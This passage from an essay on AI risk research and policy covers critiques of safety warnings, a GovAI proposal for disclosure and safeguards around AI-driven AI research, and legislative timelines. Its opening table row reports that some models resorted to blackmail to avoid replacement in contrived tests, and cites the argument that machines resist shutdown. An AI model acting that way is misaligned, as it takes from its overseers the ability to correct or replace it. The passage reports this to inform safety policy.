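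| A machine will try to avoid being switched off because that would stop it achieving its objective (Russell) | Some models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement in contrived tests, but no known system has lastingly resisted shutdown |

Early researchers did better on general problems than on specific designs. Work on mathematical proofs of safe goals has had little direct use so far, but the idea of instrumental convergence helped people understand the Hugging Face attack. This fits quite well with Ord's advice that, early on, it is better to work out what could go wrong than to perfect a solution for one design.

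Critics also complained that talk of danger was hostile to progress. Mark Zuckerberg said that people arguing against AI were arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He pointed out that accidents had greatly slowed the nuclear industry's growth. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity a year as it had just before Chernobyl. The psychologist Steven Pinker expected a culture of safety to remove the serious risks from AI. Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong and preventing it.

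Others complain that warnings feed hype by making AI products sound more powerful than they are. Some warnings probably do. But careful measurement can reduce hype, as when METR's estimate for Anthropic was far more modest than Anthropic staff's own figures.

The worry that early work speeds up the race is harder to answer. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, had interested many people in building it and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Safety researchers also helped develop training on human feedback, which later made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

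In the earlier example, suppose the study itself raises the chance of the hazard from 5% to 10%. If people can still build the guard in time, the expected loss is 6, compared with 50 without the study. If they never build it, the expected loss rises to 100. Research that attracts attention to AI but produces no usable protection can therefore be worse than no research. By late 2026, AI companies hardly needed outsiders to convince them that powerful AI was worth building. The concern about attracting attention is therefore now a better reason to be careful about publishing methods for making AI more capable than to avoid measuring what it can do.

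### What there is still time to measure

In late 2026, the most useful map would show how much AI research AI is doing and whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Most of the data are inside the companies. Alan Chan and his co-authors argue in the GovAI paper that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify what to report. They propose that policymakers consider requiring companies to tell governments and outside auditors about:

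- how they divide research spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers;
- how much of the research AI does, and how fast algorithms are improving;
- which important research decisions involve AI, and who oversees it;
- incidents involving AI systems used inside the company.

The spending figures would help economists estimate r without having to guess how much computing goes to research, which Whitfill and Wu had to guess. Chan and his co-authors also suggest that independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies full time, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

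These measures would only produce information, which is of little use unless people can act on bad results. The GovAI paper suggests preparing several safeguards, including limits on how fast capabilities may grow, ways to pause particular work in a data centre, isolated networks for risky experiments and tools for checking that countries keep their agreements. It also warns that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except its favourite.

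Nobody knows how much time is left. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found researchers divided over recursive self-improvement and when it might happen. Chan and his co-authors say some tentative extrapolations point to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also calculate that, if AI did all the research and r stayed at its past level, progress could become ten times as fast within another 17 months or so. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing and data. In two of the three research fields behind the estimate, the 90% range for r also extends below 1, where progress would slow down instead.

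If the early dates are right, ordinary lawmaking would barely keep up. In December 2025, New York adopted the RAISE Act, one of the reporting laws Chan and his co-authors find inadequate. It takes effect in January 2027. A new law passed in mid-2027 with the same delay would produce its first reports after the middle of 2028. Companies could move much faster if they chose to, since METR finished its assessment of Anthropic within three months of starting. If automation takes until the 2030s, the reports required by the new law would arrive years before it.
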